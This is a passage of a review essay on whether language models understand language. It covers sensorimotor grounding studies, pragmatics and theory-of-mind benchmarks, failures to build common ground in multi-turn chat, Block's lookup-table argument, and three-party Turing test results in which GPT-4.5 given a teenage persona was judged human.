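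This score makes GPT-4 look worse than it was. Each case involved five further statements, and one disagreement was enough to fail. If the disagreements were independent, a model that agreed on 73 per cent of individual statements would get about the same score, since 0.73⁵ is roughly 0.21. Agreeing on only 73 per cent would still be a serious weakness in a conversational partner. Current models may do much better, but a high score on ordinary puzzles wouldn't establish that, because GPT-4 scored highly on those too.

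### Words for smells and movements

The Othello experiment involves no real board, so it doesn't test whether a network's representations are grounded. Researchers can look for the effects of missing experience by asking a model about words that people connect with their senses and bodies.

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared models' ratings of about 4,400 words with ratings from two existing collections, one by 829 people and the other by 3,500. Seven of the rated features were general, such as how pleasant or exciting a word was. Six concerned the senses, including sensations inside the body, and five concerned movements of particular body parts. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM were trained on text, while GPT-4 and Gemini were also trained on images.

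The models received nearly the same instructions as the people. When the researchers asked how much a model experienced a word through smell or movement, it kept replying that it had no body, so they asked instead how much human beings experienced the word that way.

People disagree about such ratings too, so Xu and colleagues checked whether a model agreed with individual people less than the people agreed with one another. They found no evidence that it did in 16 of 28 comparisons for the general features, 4 of 24 for the senses and 2 of 20 for movement. All six of these results for the senses and movement came from GPT-4.

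Learning from images seemed to help. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 most for the features that people associate with sight, and the strength of that association explained about 70 per cent of the variation in improvement. In the same comparison between Gemini and PaLM, it explained 26 per cent. GPT-4 differed in many other ways too, but a general improvement wouldn't obviously be largest for visual features.

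Two findings give reason to doubt that images were responsible. Xu and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3, which takes only text, did about as well as GPT-4. In a later study, the sight ratings from GPT-4o-mini, which accepts images, had a correlation of −0.08 with people's, its worst result on any feature.

In that later study, *How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) also closed much of the gap by training GPT-4o-mini on people's ratings of words. The correlation between the model's pattern of word similarities and people's rose from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings raised the correlation for English words to 0.58, so the model had learned more than a list of English answers. However, training it on similar material in a question-and-answer format did little to improve its ratings.

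The training gave the model no new senses. Either it already had much of the information and learned to express it as ratings, or it learned the pattern of human ratings from the examples. Either way, the ratings measure what a model can report about people's experience. Someone blind from birth can learn that people see sunsets rather than hear them, and Xu and colleagues cite evidence that such people represent colours much as sighted people do. A model with perfect ratings might know about every sense only in the way a person blind from birth knows about sight.

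In *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, a commentary on Xu's study, Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) ask how much sensory experience language already contains. If it contains a lot, researchers can't easily separate what people learn through words and what they learn by looking and touching. *Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts* (2026) tries to predict sensorimotor and embodiment ratings from older, simpler representations of words. It avoids large language models because they may have learned from pictures or from the published ratings themselves.

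The differences between models and people may extend beyond words for physical things. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) reports that language models also anchor the meanings of abstract concepts differently from people.

### Systems that see and act

By 2026, many systems called language models took more than text as input. Van Duijn and colleagues use "language model" broadly to include models that process images and tool commands. They describe an agent as a language model plus a harness, which is ordinary code that calls the model, runs its tools and keeps track of the task.

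Suppose such an agent looks up the 6.15 in a station's live database. If the staff move the train to another platform, the database changes and so does the agent's answer. That answer is connected to a particular train in much the same way as the clerk's is when he reads his screen. This may be all the traveller needs. But the clerk also knows what trains are like from having seen and boarded them, and a database can't supply that knowledge. Pictures and sound can supply part of it by enabling a system to recognise a train when one arrives.

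People who raise the grounding objection disagree about whether new sources of information would answer it. Searle argued that a robot's camera would supply only more symbols, and he could say the same about a microphone or a timetable, so no new source would satisfy him. Bender and Koller's argument concerns only systems that learn from form alone, so they can accept at least some newer systems as exceptions.

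Harnad's position is harder to apply. He writes that language models "completely lack" grounding in the senses and movement. That is fair for a model trained only on text, but a system that learns to recognise horses and stripes from pictures does some of what his 1990 proposal required. His later standard is that a machine must match people's abilities with things. Looking up a train wouldn't meet that standard, and recognising one in a photograph probably wouldn't either.

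This requirement may be too strict. Even some psychologists who think human concepts depend on grounding don't confine it to the body. *Issues in Grounded Cognition and How to Solve Them* also grounds concepts in a person's situation and in regularities in the environment, such as gravity. A robot could learn about gravity by dropping things, long before it could do everything a person can.

Mollo and Millière hold that a network's words are grounded only if success in the world shapes what the network learns. Using a tool doesn't change the network, so on their account a successful search doesn't ground its words. If a robot learned from its own successes and failures which objects it could lift, its word "heavy" would depend on more than what people had written about weight. Xu and colleagues hope that future models will learn through sensors and robots.

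*Symbols and grounding in large language models* points out that researchers still disagree about how much grounding matters to human meaning. It proposes looking for measurable differences between models that learn only from text and models with grounded concepts, because without such differences there is little basis for saying that grounding matters to questions about meaning.

The most informative experiment would compare two models of the same size, trained on the same text, one of which also learned from pictures, sound and the results of moving objects with a robot arm. Researchers would ask both models typed questions about new physical situations, such as whether a wet suitcase would slide off a sloping luggage rack. They would describe each situation in several ways, change it halfway through, and check the answers by physically testing the situation. They would also alter each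 model's internal record of the suitcase to see whether all the answers that depended on it changed.

If the text-only model answered correctly and consistently, that would show that text can provide a usable world model. If the grounded model did clearly better, that would show that a lack of grounding limits what a program can work out in conversation, as Harnad once expected. If the two did equally well, Searle could still deny that either meant anything by its answers, but a lack of grounding would no longer be a reason to expect the text-only model to misunderstand what people tell it about the world.

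## Whether language models keep track of what a speaker knows and means

Suppose the 6.15 train has moved to platform 4, but a traveller has seen only the printed timetable, which puts it on platform 6. To help her, a station clerk needs to know both where the train is and where she thinks it is. He also has to work out what she wants from the little she says, and change his mind if her next remark shows he was wrong. Researchers have tested language models on all of these abilities, but mostly with written stories about other people, which require much less than a conversation does.

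### Choosing the intended meaning

*A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models* (Hu, Floyd and colleagues, 2022) compares how seven models and 374 people answered multiple-choice questions about irony, white lies, indirect requests and similar uses of language. In one question, Nate is about to leave the house when his wife points at a full bag of garbage and asks whether he is going out. The possible answers are that she wants him to take the bag with him, tell her his plans, bring friends over, or spend more time with the family.

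The largest models did better than chance on almost every task and sometimes came close to people. When OpenAI's text-davinci-002 chose wrongly, it mostly picked the literal reading (that Nate's wife wants to know his plans), as people did when they chose wrongly. The models had the most trouble with jokes, irony and remarks that break Grice's maxims.

Hu and colleagues then removed the stories and kept only the remarks. Accuracy fell most for irony, for both people and models. This makes sense because a father who says "Oh, it is so pleasant here" is being ironic only if his children are fighting in the back seat. When the researchers kept the stories but shuffled their words, the models still did reasonably well on most tasks. The vocabulary of a story was often enough, as it was for PARRY. People can also get a clear picture from a list like "skid, crash, hospital", so the models' success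 isn't worthless, but a good score is weak evidence that a model has followed who wants what from whom.

Ruis, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding*, used a simpler test with 600 short exchanges. In one, Esther asks Juan if he can come to her party on Friday and Juan says "I have to work". A model passes if it gives a higher probability to the continuation "which means no" than to "which means yes". People were right 86 per cent of the time. GPT-3, which had learned only to predict text, scored 58 per cent, and BlenderBot, which had further training on conversations, scored 53. Five of the six models that had further training on a wide variety of instructions scored above 70, and GPT-4 reached 82, matching people when the researchers prompted it to reason step by step. So at that size, models learned little about implicature from prediction alone, but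 most of those also trained to follow instructions learned a lot.

In the latest results, language models were worse than people at recognising implicatures in recorded conversations. Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models*, tested models up to GPT-5.4. On 144 invented exchanges, people recognised 91 per cent of the implicatures and GPT-5.4 recognised 81 per cent. On 50 exchanges from recorded telephone conversations, people recognised 78 per cent and the best model, Llama 3.3, recognised 60 per cent. The other leading models did worse than guessing.

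A score below chance suggests a problem with the comparison. People rated how likely each implied statement was on a seven-point scale, while the models had to answer "true" or "false". In one of the telephone conversations, a speaker says "We're close to the golf course", and the implied statement is that the family golfs near home. A person using the scale can rate that fairly likely, but a cautious reader limited to "true" or "false" might well answer "false", because nobody has said that the family plays golf.

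Some of the high scores are suspect too. Two models got every "some, so not all" implicature right without being given the sentence that was supposed to imply it. They evidently rated statements like "not all places do this" as plausible anyway.

### Taking it back

A speaker can cancel an implicature, as the passer-by could have done with his remark about the garage, and the listener then has to revise what he inferred. In an example from the same study, Bo asks Aya whether he can help, and she says she thinks Cai was looking for someone to buy drinks. Bo concludes that he could buy them. If Aya then adds that someone must have bought them by now, Bo should drop the idea, or at least check with Cai first.

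In the telephone conversations, people recognised the implicature and then revised it in 72 per cent of cases. The best model, Qwen 3, did so in 40 per cent. GPT-5.4 kept its view after 96 per cent of irrelevant remarks, but adjusted its view in the right direction after only 32 per cent of the remarks that should have strengthened or weakened it. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues conclude that models are better at maintaining beliefs than at changing them.

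The scoring exaggerates this contrast. The researchers estimated GPT-5.4's confidence by asking it each question ten times. If it answered "true" all ten times, a strengthening remark could not raise its confidence, and the scoring counted this as a failure to update. To get credit for keeping a view, it only had to stay on the same side of the line between "true" and "false". Qwen did badly on the combined test mostly because it had often failed to recognise the implicature in the first place. Its confidence fell after a cancelling remark in 84 per cent of cases, against 92 per cent for people, though even a tiny shift counted because the researchers could read its exact probabilities.

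### False beliefs

Psychologists have a standard test of whether a child can keep someone else's beliefs apart from the facts. In a story, one person puts an object somewhere and leaves the room, and another person moves it. The child has to say where the first person will look for it. At about four, children usually start to answer correctly that the person will look in the old place. Psychologists call the underlying ability theory of mind.

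Discover Magazine's *Have AI Language Models Achieved Theory of Mind?* reports that Michal Kosinski, a psychologist at Stanford, claimed in February 2023 that theory of mind had emerged spontaneously in recent language models. For the version he published in 2024, a research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote 40 new stories, so the models could not have memorised them. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children do. The same survey describes a 2024 study by Strachan and colleagues in which GPT-4 matched people on tests of false belief and beat them on tests of irony and other non-literal remarks.

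In a common theory-of-mind test, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and believes the label. In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) made small changes to such stories, including making the bag transparent. The person could then see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 still answered that they would expect chocolate.

A theory-of-mind test can be valid for children without being valid for programs. A four-year-old hasn't read hundreds of versions of the test story with the answers attached, so she has fewer ways to get it right without thinking about what the person in it knows. Kosinski's results therefore needn't force the choice described in *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025), that either the tests are valid and the models have theory of mind, or the models don't have it and psychologists must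 rethink the tests, perhaps even for children.

Newer models do much better. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, tested GPT-5, Claude and others that generate a chain of reasoning before they answer. The models made almost no mistakes on ordinary false-belief stories, including ones about what one character thinks another believes. The researchers also wrote new stories based on Ullman's changes, and the models handled most of these. With its reasoning switched off, however, Claude said that a man who had just put toys in a box and labelled it "nike shoes" would believe the label, though it corrected itself when the researchers asked why. The researchers conclude that reasoning makes models more reliable at finding answers they could already reach, but doesn't give them a new ability.

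No model fully solved two of the changes. One was the transparent container. In the other, the object was *on* something instead of *in* it, so anyone who came in could see it. Adu leaves a flower on a chest and goes to school, and Lin moves it to a suitcase. Claude answered that Adu would look on the chest, after reasoning that this was "a classic false belief task". De Haan and colleagues suggest that a solver has to picture the scene. Claude's reasoning suggests a simpler explanation, that it recognised a famous puzzle and gave the famous answer. (The answer isn't obviously wrong, either. Adu might glance at the chest first, and the study has no human scores for these stories.)

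If that explanation is right, models should also go wrong when a similar story contains no false belief at all. Some do. De Haan and colleagues reprint results from a benchmark in which some characters are mistaken about where an object is and others are right:

| Model | Correct when the character is mistaken | Correct when the character is right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5% | 80.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77% | 59.5% |
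| o1-preview | 100% | 36% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5% | 28.5% |

The last two models had apparently learned to predict that people in such stories would be wrong. A clerk with this habit would keep explaining the platform change to travellers who had just told him about it. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and GPT-5 may not share the problem. A paper in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that GPT-5 put a probability of about 100 per cent on a character looking where she falsely believed an object to be. It was free of the "curse of knowledge", the tendency of people who know the truth to overestimate how much others know. But a program that assumed everyone was mistaken would have got the same score, so the result doesn't rule out the earlier models' problem in GPT-5.

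Another benchmark in de Haan and colleagues' table is closer to conversation. Its characters miss parts of a discussion, and the model has to work out who knows what. On the strictest measure, which requires a correct answer to every question about a discussion, o1-preview succeeded 44 per cent of the time and GPT-4o 11 per cent.

### Playing against someone

In all of these tests, the model reads about other people. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had models play a game instead. The player is an employee who can work or shirk, and the opponent, a simple program, is an employer who can inspect or not. Over 150 rounds, the opponent adapts to what the player seems to expect, so the player does best by thinking about how its own moves look from the opponent's side.

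With an ordinary prompt, GPT-4.1 earned an average of 18.5 points a round, far fewer than people did. When the researchers first asked it to predict the opponent's move, then used its prediction to choose the best reply, it earned 27.8. GPT-5 earned 26.6 without this help. Both scores were about the same as people's. In rock-paper-scissors against opponents of varying sophistication, GPT-5 adjusted how many steps ahead it reasoned and outperformed the human players.

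GPT-4.1 could therefore predict its opponent better than its ordinary play suggested. But earnings do not reliably show how well a model predicts, since Gemini earned more when the researchers asked it for predictions, even though those predictions were worse than chance. Sohail and colleagues therefore fitted mathematical models of different strategies to the players' choices to see which best explained them. The games show that a language model can anticipate an opponent who is reacting to it, at least when the opponent has two or three possible moves and never says anything.

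### Rewordings and gestures

People often phrase the same request in different ways, and a partner who grasps what they want should give much the same answer each time. Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, turned this idea into a measurement:

1. They wrote 24 kinds of question that call for a numerical estimate, on topics such as transport and personal finance.
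2. They made 12 versions of each by changing a detail that matters, such as the income in a question about tax. They count these as 12 different intents.
3. They produced ten wordings by translating each question through a series of languages and back into English.
4. They put every wording to five Llama and Gemma models, aiming for 25 answers each time, and collected nearly 1.8 million answers.
5. They divided the variation in the answers into three shares that add up to one:

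intent + wording + remainder = 1

The intent share measures how much the average answer changes from one intent to another. The wording share, which would ideally be zero, measures how much the average answer changes between wordings of the same question. The remainder is the variation among answers to identical questions.

In the two smallest models, intent accounted for about 20 per cent of the variation, and most of the rest was residual. In the three larger models, intent accounted for about 50 per cent, but they were also more sensitive to wording.

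The method is neat, but it tests an easy part of understanding intent. A model can notice a changed income by reading a number the user typed, without working out an unstated purpose. Kunievsky and Evans give models one intent in ten wordings, whereas the traveller in the railway example uses one phrase to ask for different things at the information desk and the ticket window. A low intent share is also ambiguous, because a model that understands the question perfectly but is unsure of the answer will give scattered estimates.

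*Unveiling the Limits of Large Language Models in Inferring Pragmatic Meaning* (Eo and Lim, 2026) tests whether models can interpret replies that contain no words. One person asks a question or makes a request, and the other replies with silence, a facial expression or a movement. The models receive silence as three dots, facial expressions as emojis and movements as short descriptions. For example, a manager tells an employee to write ten pages of a report every day, and the employee points to a broken laptop. The model is told that both people are taking the conversation seriously and has to choose the best of five interpretations.

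| | Indirect reply in words | Reply without words |
|---|---|---|
| People | 99% | 91% |
| OpenAI's o3 | 96% | 73% |
| Qwen, 72 billion parameters | 94% | 76% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 94% | 54% |
| GPT-4o | 82% | 46% |

The models did worst on silence, averaging 45 per cent. The replies in words seem to have been too easy to be a good comparison, since a model with only 3.8 billion parameters got all of them right. Even so, when the replies had no words, accuracy fell by 8 percentage points for people and 23 for o3.

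In more than half of their errors, the models chose a safe description of the exchange over an interpretation that could be wrong. For example, when B met A's request for help with silence, one option was that A is asking a question and B is not responding, which is true but isn't what B meant. Worked examples in the prompt helped the larger models considerably, and o3 most of all, so these models could make more of these inferences than they did by default. The same caution may explain the "false" answers about the golf course.

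### A picture of the user

In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model represents the person it is talking to, which the evidence above does not show. They trained probes to predict the user's apparent age, gender, education and social class from the internal states of a Llama 2 chatbot. When they shifted those states along the directions the probes had found, the chatbot's replies changed to suit a different kind of user.

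This meets both parts of the definition of modelling a speaker, because the chatbot holds information about its user and changing that information changes its replies. It is better evidence than any test score, since a model could choose the right option about Nate's wife without representing anyone.

But the probes mostly found a stereotype of the user. Wilks and Catizone had warned that storing features such as a partner's age is not enough. A clerk can't tell from a traveller's age whether she has heard about the platform change. Even PARRY's few scores represented what its interviewer wanted. Researchers could use the same method to look for a record of what a user knows and wants, and an experiment that found such a record and changed it would be far more informative.

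### Building common ground

In conversation, people constantly check that they understand each other by asking what the other person means, saying that they follow, and going back over anything that seems unclear. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh and colleagues (2024) had language models write one party's turns in real conversations, including lessons and emotional support. The models produced far fewer of these checks than the people had, and mostly wrote as if common ground already existed.

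In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and colleagues (2025) took complete instructions for tasks such as writing code, split them into pieces, and had a simulated user reveal one piece per turn. Performance fell by an average of 39 per cent. Most of the loss disappeared when the researchers put the same pieces into a single message as a list, so it came mainly from spreading the instructions over several turns, not from information lost in splitting them. The models produced full solutions early on, based on assumptions about the missing details, and then relied too heavily on those solutions when later messages showed that they were wrong.

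The models in these two studies are much less capable than those of late 2026, but the results fit GPT-5.4's apparent tendency not to revise its interpretation of an implicature.

A program can explain what Nate's wife means and still fail to ask its own user what she means. The person who wrote the question about Nate had already noticed that the remark needed interpreting, put every relevant fact into three sentences, and included the right answer among the options. In a conversation, nobody points out which remark is ambiguous. The model has to detect that information is missing, decide whether to ask for it, keep track of what it has assumed, and drop an assumption when the user contradicts it. A multiple-choice test requires none of this, so a high score on one is little evidence that a model can do it.

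Training may explain part of the gap, because the people whose ratings shape a chatbot often judge a single reply. Suppose seven out of ten people who type a certain request mean the same thing by it. A chatbot that guesses this meaning and writes a full answer will please seven raters, while one that asks a question gives none of the ten an answer yet. The other three would have been better off with the question, but the problems caused by a wrong guess appear several turns later, when nobody is rating. Shaikh and colleagues found that training on this kind of preference data reduces how often models check for common ground. Ruis and colleagues had earlier found that training on instructions greatly improved the interpretation of implicatures. The same general kind of training can therefore make a model better at interpreting remarks but less likely to ask what the speaker means.

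This accounts well for models that seldom ask, but less well for models that fail to recover. By the last turn in Laban and colleagues' experiment, the model had all the information it needed, and a rater would surely have preferred the right solution. The gains from better prompts in the gestures study and the employee game suggest that models often have information about the other party that they don't use unless prompted. The difference between a missing ability and an unused one may not matter much to a user, but it matters to a developer because better incentives can fix only the second.

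Until someone fixes it, users have to compensate by supplying the common ground themselves, as Weizenbaum's users supplied the understanding that ELIZA lacked. But as they supply more context, the model's grasp of it gets worse, a paradox Gvoždiak calls "context frustration". Someone whose conversation has gone wrong often does best to start again and put everything into one message.

### Whose pragmatics?

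These tests may hold language models to the wrong standard, because most of them rely on the Gricean assumptions that Gvoždiak thinks don't suit predictive systems. He cites R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues, who found that models do better when a task is common in their training text and when the right answer is itself a likely piece of text. This might help explain why models handle invented exchanges better than real ones. For example, "I have to work" is a stock excuse, but people don't usually mention living close to a golf course to say that they play.

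The alternative Gvoždiak prefers is the Rational Speech Act framework, which describes implicature with probabilities instead of maxims. Take a teacher who says "some passed", and suppose that beforehand it was equally likely that all the pupils passed or that only some did:

1. A literal listener considers only whether the sentence is true. "Some passed" is true in both cases, so he gives each a probability of 1/2. "All passed" would have made him certain that they all did.
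2. A speaker prefers words that would lead this listener to the truth. If only some passed, she has to say "some". If all passed, "all" works twice as well as "some" (1 against 1/2), so she says "all" with probability 2/3 and "some" with probability 1/3.
3. A listener who hears "some" reasons backwards from how such a speaker chooses:

P(only some passed | "some") = (1 × 1/2) / (1 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1/2) = 3/4

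The listener has gone from 1/2 to 3/4 without applying a maxim, and further evidence can move him either way. This kind of inference suits a system that works with probabilities. It might also be fairer to mark some of the tests by the probabilities a model assigns, since a model that finds golf 60 per cent likely is closer to a human listener than a bare "false" suggests.

Under this framework, a model still has to represent the speaker, because the calculation depends on what she knows and what she is trying to achieve. If the teacher has marked only half of the exams, "some passed" no longer suggests that anyone failed, and a listener who has lost track of this will draw the wrong conclusion. Gvoždiak is right that a model needn't reach an interpretation as people do, and that failing a test built on human habits doesn't prove that it understands nothing. But whichever theory of pragmatics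 one prefers, the people who use these models need them to keep track of what a speaker knows. A traveller will miss her train if she goes to platform 6 because the program failed to account for her not having heard about the change.

### What would settle it

Suppose researchers asked people to plan real journeys with a current model, and gave the traveller and the model different information. The traveller might have a heavy suitcase, while the model might have been told that the lift to platform 4 is broken. Over twenty turns, they would exchange some of this information, and a few of the facts would change. The researchers would record whether the model told travellers what they needed without repeating what they already knew, asked for clarification when a request had two plausible readings, and dropped an assumption after a correction. They would judge its performance against that of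 experienced clerks doing the same job.

The researchers would also look inside the model for a record of whether the traveller has heard about the lift, and change it from "heard" to "not heard". If the model then told her about the lift again, but still gave the same answer when asked whether the lift was working, it would have separate records of the station and of what she knows about it. That result, together with scores close to the clerks', would establish that the model keeps track of a speaker.

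If the scores were poor, the researchers could retrain the model, rewarding it for the outcomes of whole journeys instead of for single replies. If it then started to ask questions and recover from its mistakes on new kinds of journey, the earlier training would have caused the poor scores. If it still lost track of who had heard what, and the researchers found no record of this inside it, the critics would be right that it can interpret a remark without modelling the person who made it.

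## What it shows when people take a program for a person

Experiments like that one are slow and expensive, and the Turing test looks like an easier alternative. If a program could pass under open questioning only by parsing sentences, knowing about the world and keeping track of the person asking, then passing would be evidence that it does all three. PARRY gives a reason to doubt that passing requires these abilities, because psychiatrists trying to identify the machine did no better when the program replied at random. But they only read transcripts, and harder tests are possible.

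### A machine with every reply ready

The philosopher Ned Block argued that no typed conversation, however long and searching, could settle whether a machine is intelligent. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), he imagines programmers who write out every possible conversation of up to an hour in which one party talks sensibly. Their machine only looks up replies in this list. When a judge types something, it finds a stored conversation that begins exactly like the conversation so far, and prints the next line. The machine would pass the Turing test, but Block thought it was no more intelligent than a toaster.

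Block's machine would even seem to keep track of what its partner knows. If a traveller mentions early on that she has seen only the printed timetable, every stored conversation with that opening continues sensibly, so the machine can tell her about the platform change. But no part of the machine is a record of what she knows. When Chen and colleagues altered a chatbot's internal representation of its user, its replies changed to suit a different kind of person. Changing a line in Block's list would change only that reply.

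The list would be very long. Suppose the judge sends four messages of 30 characters each, using only the 26 letters and the space. Each character can be any of 27 symbols, so the number of possible inputs is

27³⁰ × 27³⁰ × 27³⁰ × 27³⁰ = 27¹²⁰ ≈ 10¹⁷²

Nearly all of these are gibberish, which the programmers could handle by storing "what?" once. The mathematician Claude Shannon estimated in 1951 that each character of English adds only about one bit of information, as much as a coin toss, because the earlier characters usually make the next one easy to guess. On that estimate, the number of plausible inputs is about

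2¹²⁰ ≈ 10³⁶

A computer that filled in a billion replies every second would still need about three billion times the age of the universe.

Block knew that nobody could build the machine. It only had to be logically possible, because he was attacking a definition, that intelligence is just the ability to converse sensibly. The example works well against that definition, but much less well against the claim that sensible conversation is *evidence* of intelligence. Wet pavements are good evidence of rain, even though a man with a hose could in principle have wetted every pavement in town.

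The computer scientist Stuart Shieber makes this reply precise in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007). The judge chooses the questions, so the program can't know them in advance. Suppose a program has stored good replies to half of what judges might say at each turn and can't answer the rest. It will get through ten turns about once in a thousand attempts, since 0.5¹⁰ is roughly 0.001. A program small enough to exist can store replies to far less than half, so if it keeps passing, it must be able to answer messages nobody prepared it for. Shieber concludes that passing can't logically prove intelligence, but can make the alternative too improbable to matter in practice.

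Drew McDermott, also a computer scientist, asks where the replies in the table would come from. In *On the Claim that a Table-Lookup Program Could Pass the Turing Test* (2014), he rules out having people write them, because talking to the machine would then be an indirect way of talking to those people. The remaining possibility is to take a program that can already hold a conversation, run it in advance on every possible input, and save the results. Programmers do this on a small scale to make software faster. McDermott argues that we should grant the faster version whatever mental states we grant the original program.

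That last step is hard to accept, because a printed multiplication table is produced by arithmetic but doesn't do any. But McDermott's argument does show that sensible replies to everything have to come from competence somewhere. As Bender and Koller would point out, some of the competence behind a language model's replies was in the people who wrote its training text. Those people can't have supplied all the replies ready-made, because Llama 3.1, which passed one of the tests below, consists of only 405 billion numbers, about one for every 3 × 10²⁴ entries in the smaller table.

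The weak point in Shieber's argument is that a program may need to generalise very little to pass. ELIZA kept conversations going with "Please go on" and the user's own words. A vague reply suits thousands of messages, so a program needs a far smaller table of replies if the judges accept vague ones. How much passing shows about a program therefore depends on whether the judges insist on specific replies.

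### Whimsical conversation

For a long time, people mostly didn't take programs for people. From 1991, the businessman Hugh Loebner paid for an annual Turing test, in which the best program won a bronze medal and a few thousand dollars. *The Easy Intelligence Tests That AI Chatbots Fail* (Biever, 2023) reports that the test ended after 2019 because Loebner had died and the money had run out. According to *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2026), no program ever won the larger prizes offered for passing more demanding versions.

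Shieber criticised the first contest in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1994). Entrants each chose a single topic for their program. The topic for the winner, PC Therapist, was "whimsical conversation", so almost no reply would seem too irrelevant. Five of the ten judges took the program for a person. Shieber thought the prize rewarded tricks and would do nothing for research, just as a prize for flying in Leonardo's day would have gone to whoever jumped highest.

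In 2014 the program Eugene Goostman convinced 33 per cent of its judges that it was human in five-minute conversations, and the organisers announced that it had passed the Turing test. Turing had written that in about fifty years an average judge would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of telling the machine from a human after five minutes. As *Who are you?* (2026) points out, this was a prediction about machines around the year 2000, not his criterion for success. Eugene claimed to be a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which gave judges a reason to excuse its bad English and its ignorance.

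### A thousand games

The best evidence about language models comes from *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), which used a format that makes bluffing harder. Each judge typed to two partners at once on a split screen, knowing that exactly one was a person, and had at most five minutes before saying which. Earlier studies often gave the judge one partner at a time, which allowed judges to call everybody human. Older language models had lost more than nine out of ten games in the three-party format.

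The players were 126 psychology undergraduates in San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They took turns as judge and as human partner and completed 1,023 games. The programs were three language models and a version of ELIZA. Two of the models played both with and without a persona, which was a set of instructions about what kind of person to be. A program wins a game if the judge picks it as the human:

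| Program | Games won against undergraduates | Games won against Prolific users | All games |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with a persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with a persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without one | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without one | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without one | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Both models with a persona passed. Judges could not reliably tell Llama from a person, and they picked GPT-4.5 as the human significantly more often than the real person, whom they picked in only 27 per cent of those games.

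A perfect imitation would win half the time, so it is odd that a program wins 73 per cent. Jones and Bergen explain that judges compare each partner with their own idea of how people and machines behave, and a program can fit that idea better than a real person. They say the test measures humanlikeness, not intelligence. The undergraduates may have been better judges because they had more in common with their human partners and could ask about campus slang or where to have lunch, but most of them still chose GPT-4.5 over a fellow student.

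### How ELIZA did nearly as well as GPT-4.5

The experiment included ELIZA to check that the judges weren't guessing. If they had been, every program would have won about half its games, and a score of 50 per cent would mean nothing. But they picked the person over ELIZA about three times in four. So a program that passes must have more than a short list of keywords and templates.

But GPT-4.5 without a persona did not beat ELIZA by a statistically significant margin in either group of judges, partly because each group played few games. Over both groups, GPT-4.5 won 50 of 141 games and ELIZA won 31 of 133. If every game is treated as independent, chance alone would produce a gap that large only about three times in a hundred, so GPT-4.5 was probably a little more convincing than ELIZA. GPT-4o scored slightly lower than ELIZA.

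This is a strange result for a test of competence. GPT-4o can answer questions about stories, interpret most indirect replies and write working programs, and ELIZA can do none of these things. Jones and Bergen found that many of the judges who took ELIZA for a person did so because it didn't behave as they expected an AI to. One judge thought an AI wouldn't be so rude. People who have used ChatGPT expect a machine to be polite, helpful and well informed, so ELIZA's useless replies now make it seem more human.

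The persona raises the same problem, because GPT-4.5 has the same grammar and knowledge of the world with or without instructions to use slang, yet the instructions doubled its score. Jones and Bergen argue that this doesn't undermine the claim that the models passed, because every program needs instructions, and a model without any would identify itself as an AI. That seems right, but it means that much of the score reflects presentation, and that a low score is no evidence that a model lacks syntax, semantics or anything else on the list.

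A low score may be some evidence about modelling people. The instructions without a persona told GPT-4.5 that it was in a Turing test and that its goal was to convince the judge, and they supplied recent news and the rules the human partners had received. A person with a good idea of what the judge was thinking might have worked out that long, courteous answers would look suspicious. GPT-4.5 mostly didn't. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen suggests that the models are able to appear human but less able to figure out what that would take. (They may also have been able to work it out and not done so, given how much training they receive in being helpful.)

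### The nineteen-year-old

The winning persona was a young introvert who knows a lot about the internet. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), a preprint of the same study, includes the full instructions. The model had to play a 19-year-old who mostly replies in fewer than five words and has no "expansive world knowledge".

These instructions make the test easier to pass. A four-word reply leaves little room for error and can suit many questions. If a judge asks for an opinion of the new railway timetable, "havent looked at it" will do, as it would for a film trailer, a recipe or an election manifesto. The model has to recognise a question about something one could look at, but it needs no information about what a timetable is for. The shorter and vaguer the replies, the smaller the table that could have produced them, and the weaker Shieber's argument. The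 teenager's ignorance also excuses the model's poor answers, much as PARRY's illness and Eugene's age excused theirs.

Short, vague replies can't be the whole explanation, because ELIZA's replies are short and vague too, and ELIZA lost. Jones and Bergen argue that tricks of style may explain why a model fails but not why it succeeds, since each game compares it with a real person and it has to seem more human than half of these people. But if judges decide mainly by style, a program with the right style will beat real people who happen to type like a machine, without having to be better than them at anything else.

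A better defence is that playing an ignorant teenager takes knowledge. The model has to know which things a 19-year-old wouldn't know, because not knowing the wrong thing would reveal that it was a program. That is a kind of knowledge about people, but we can't tell from the games how much of it GPT-4.5 was using, because no one asked the human partners to play a part as well. Jones and Bergen wonder whether people would have matched the model's score if they had also pretended to be introverted 19-year-olds.

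### What the judges went by

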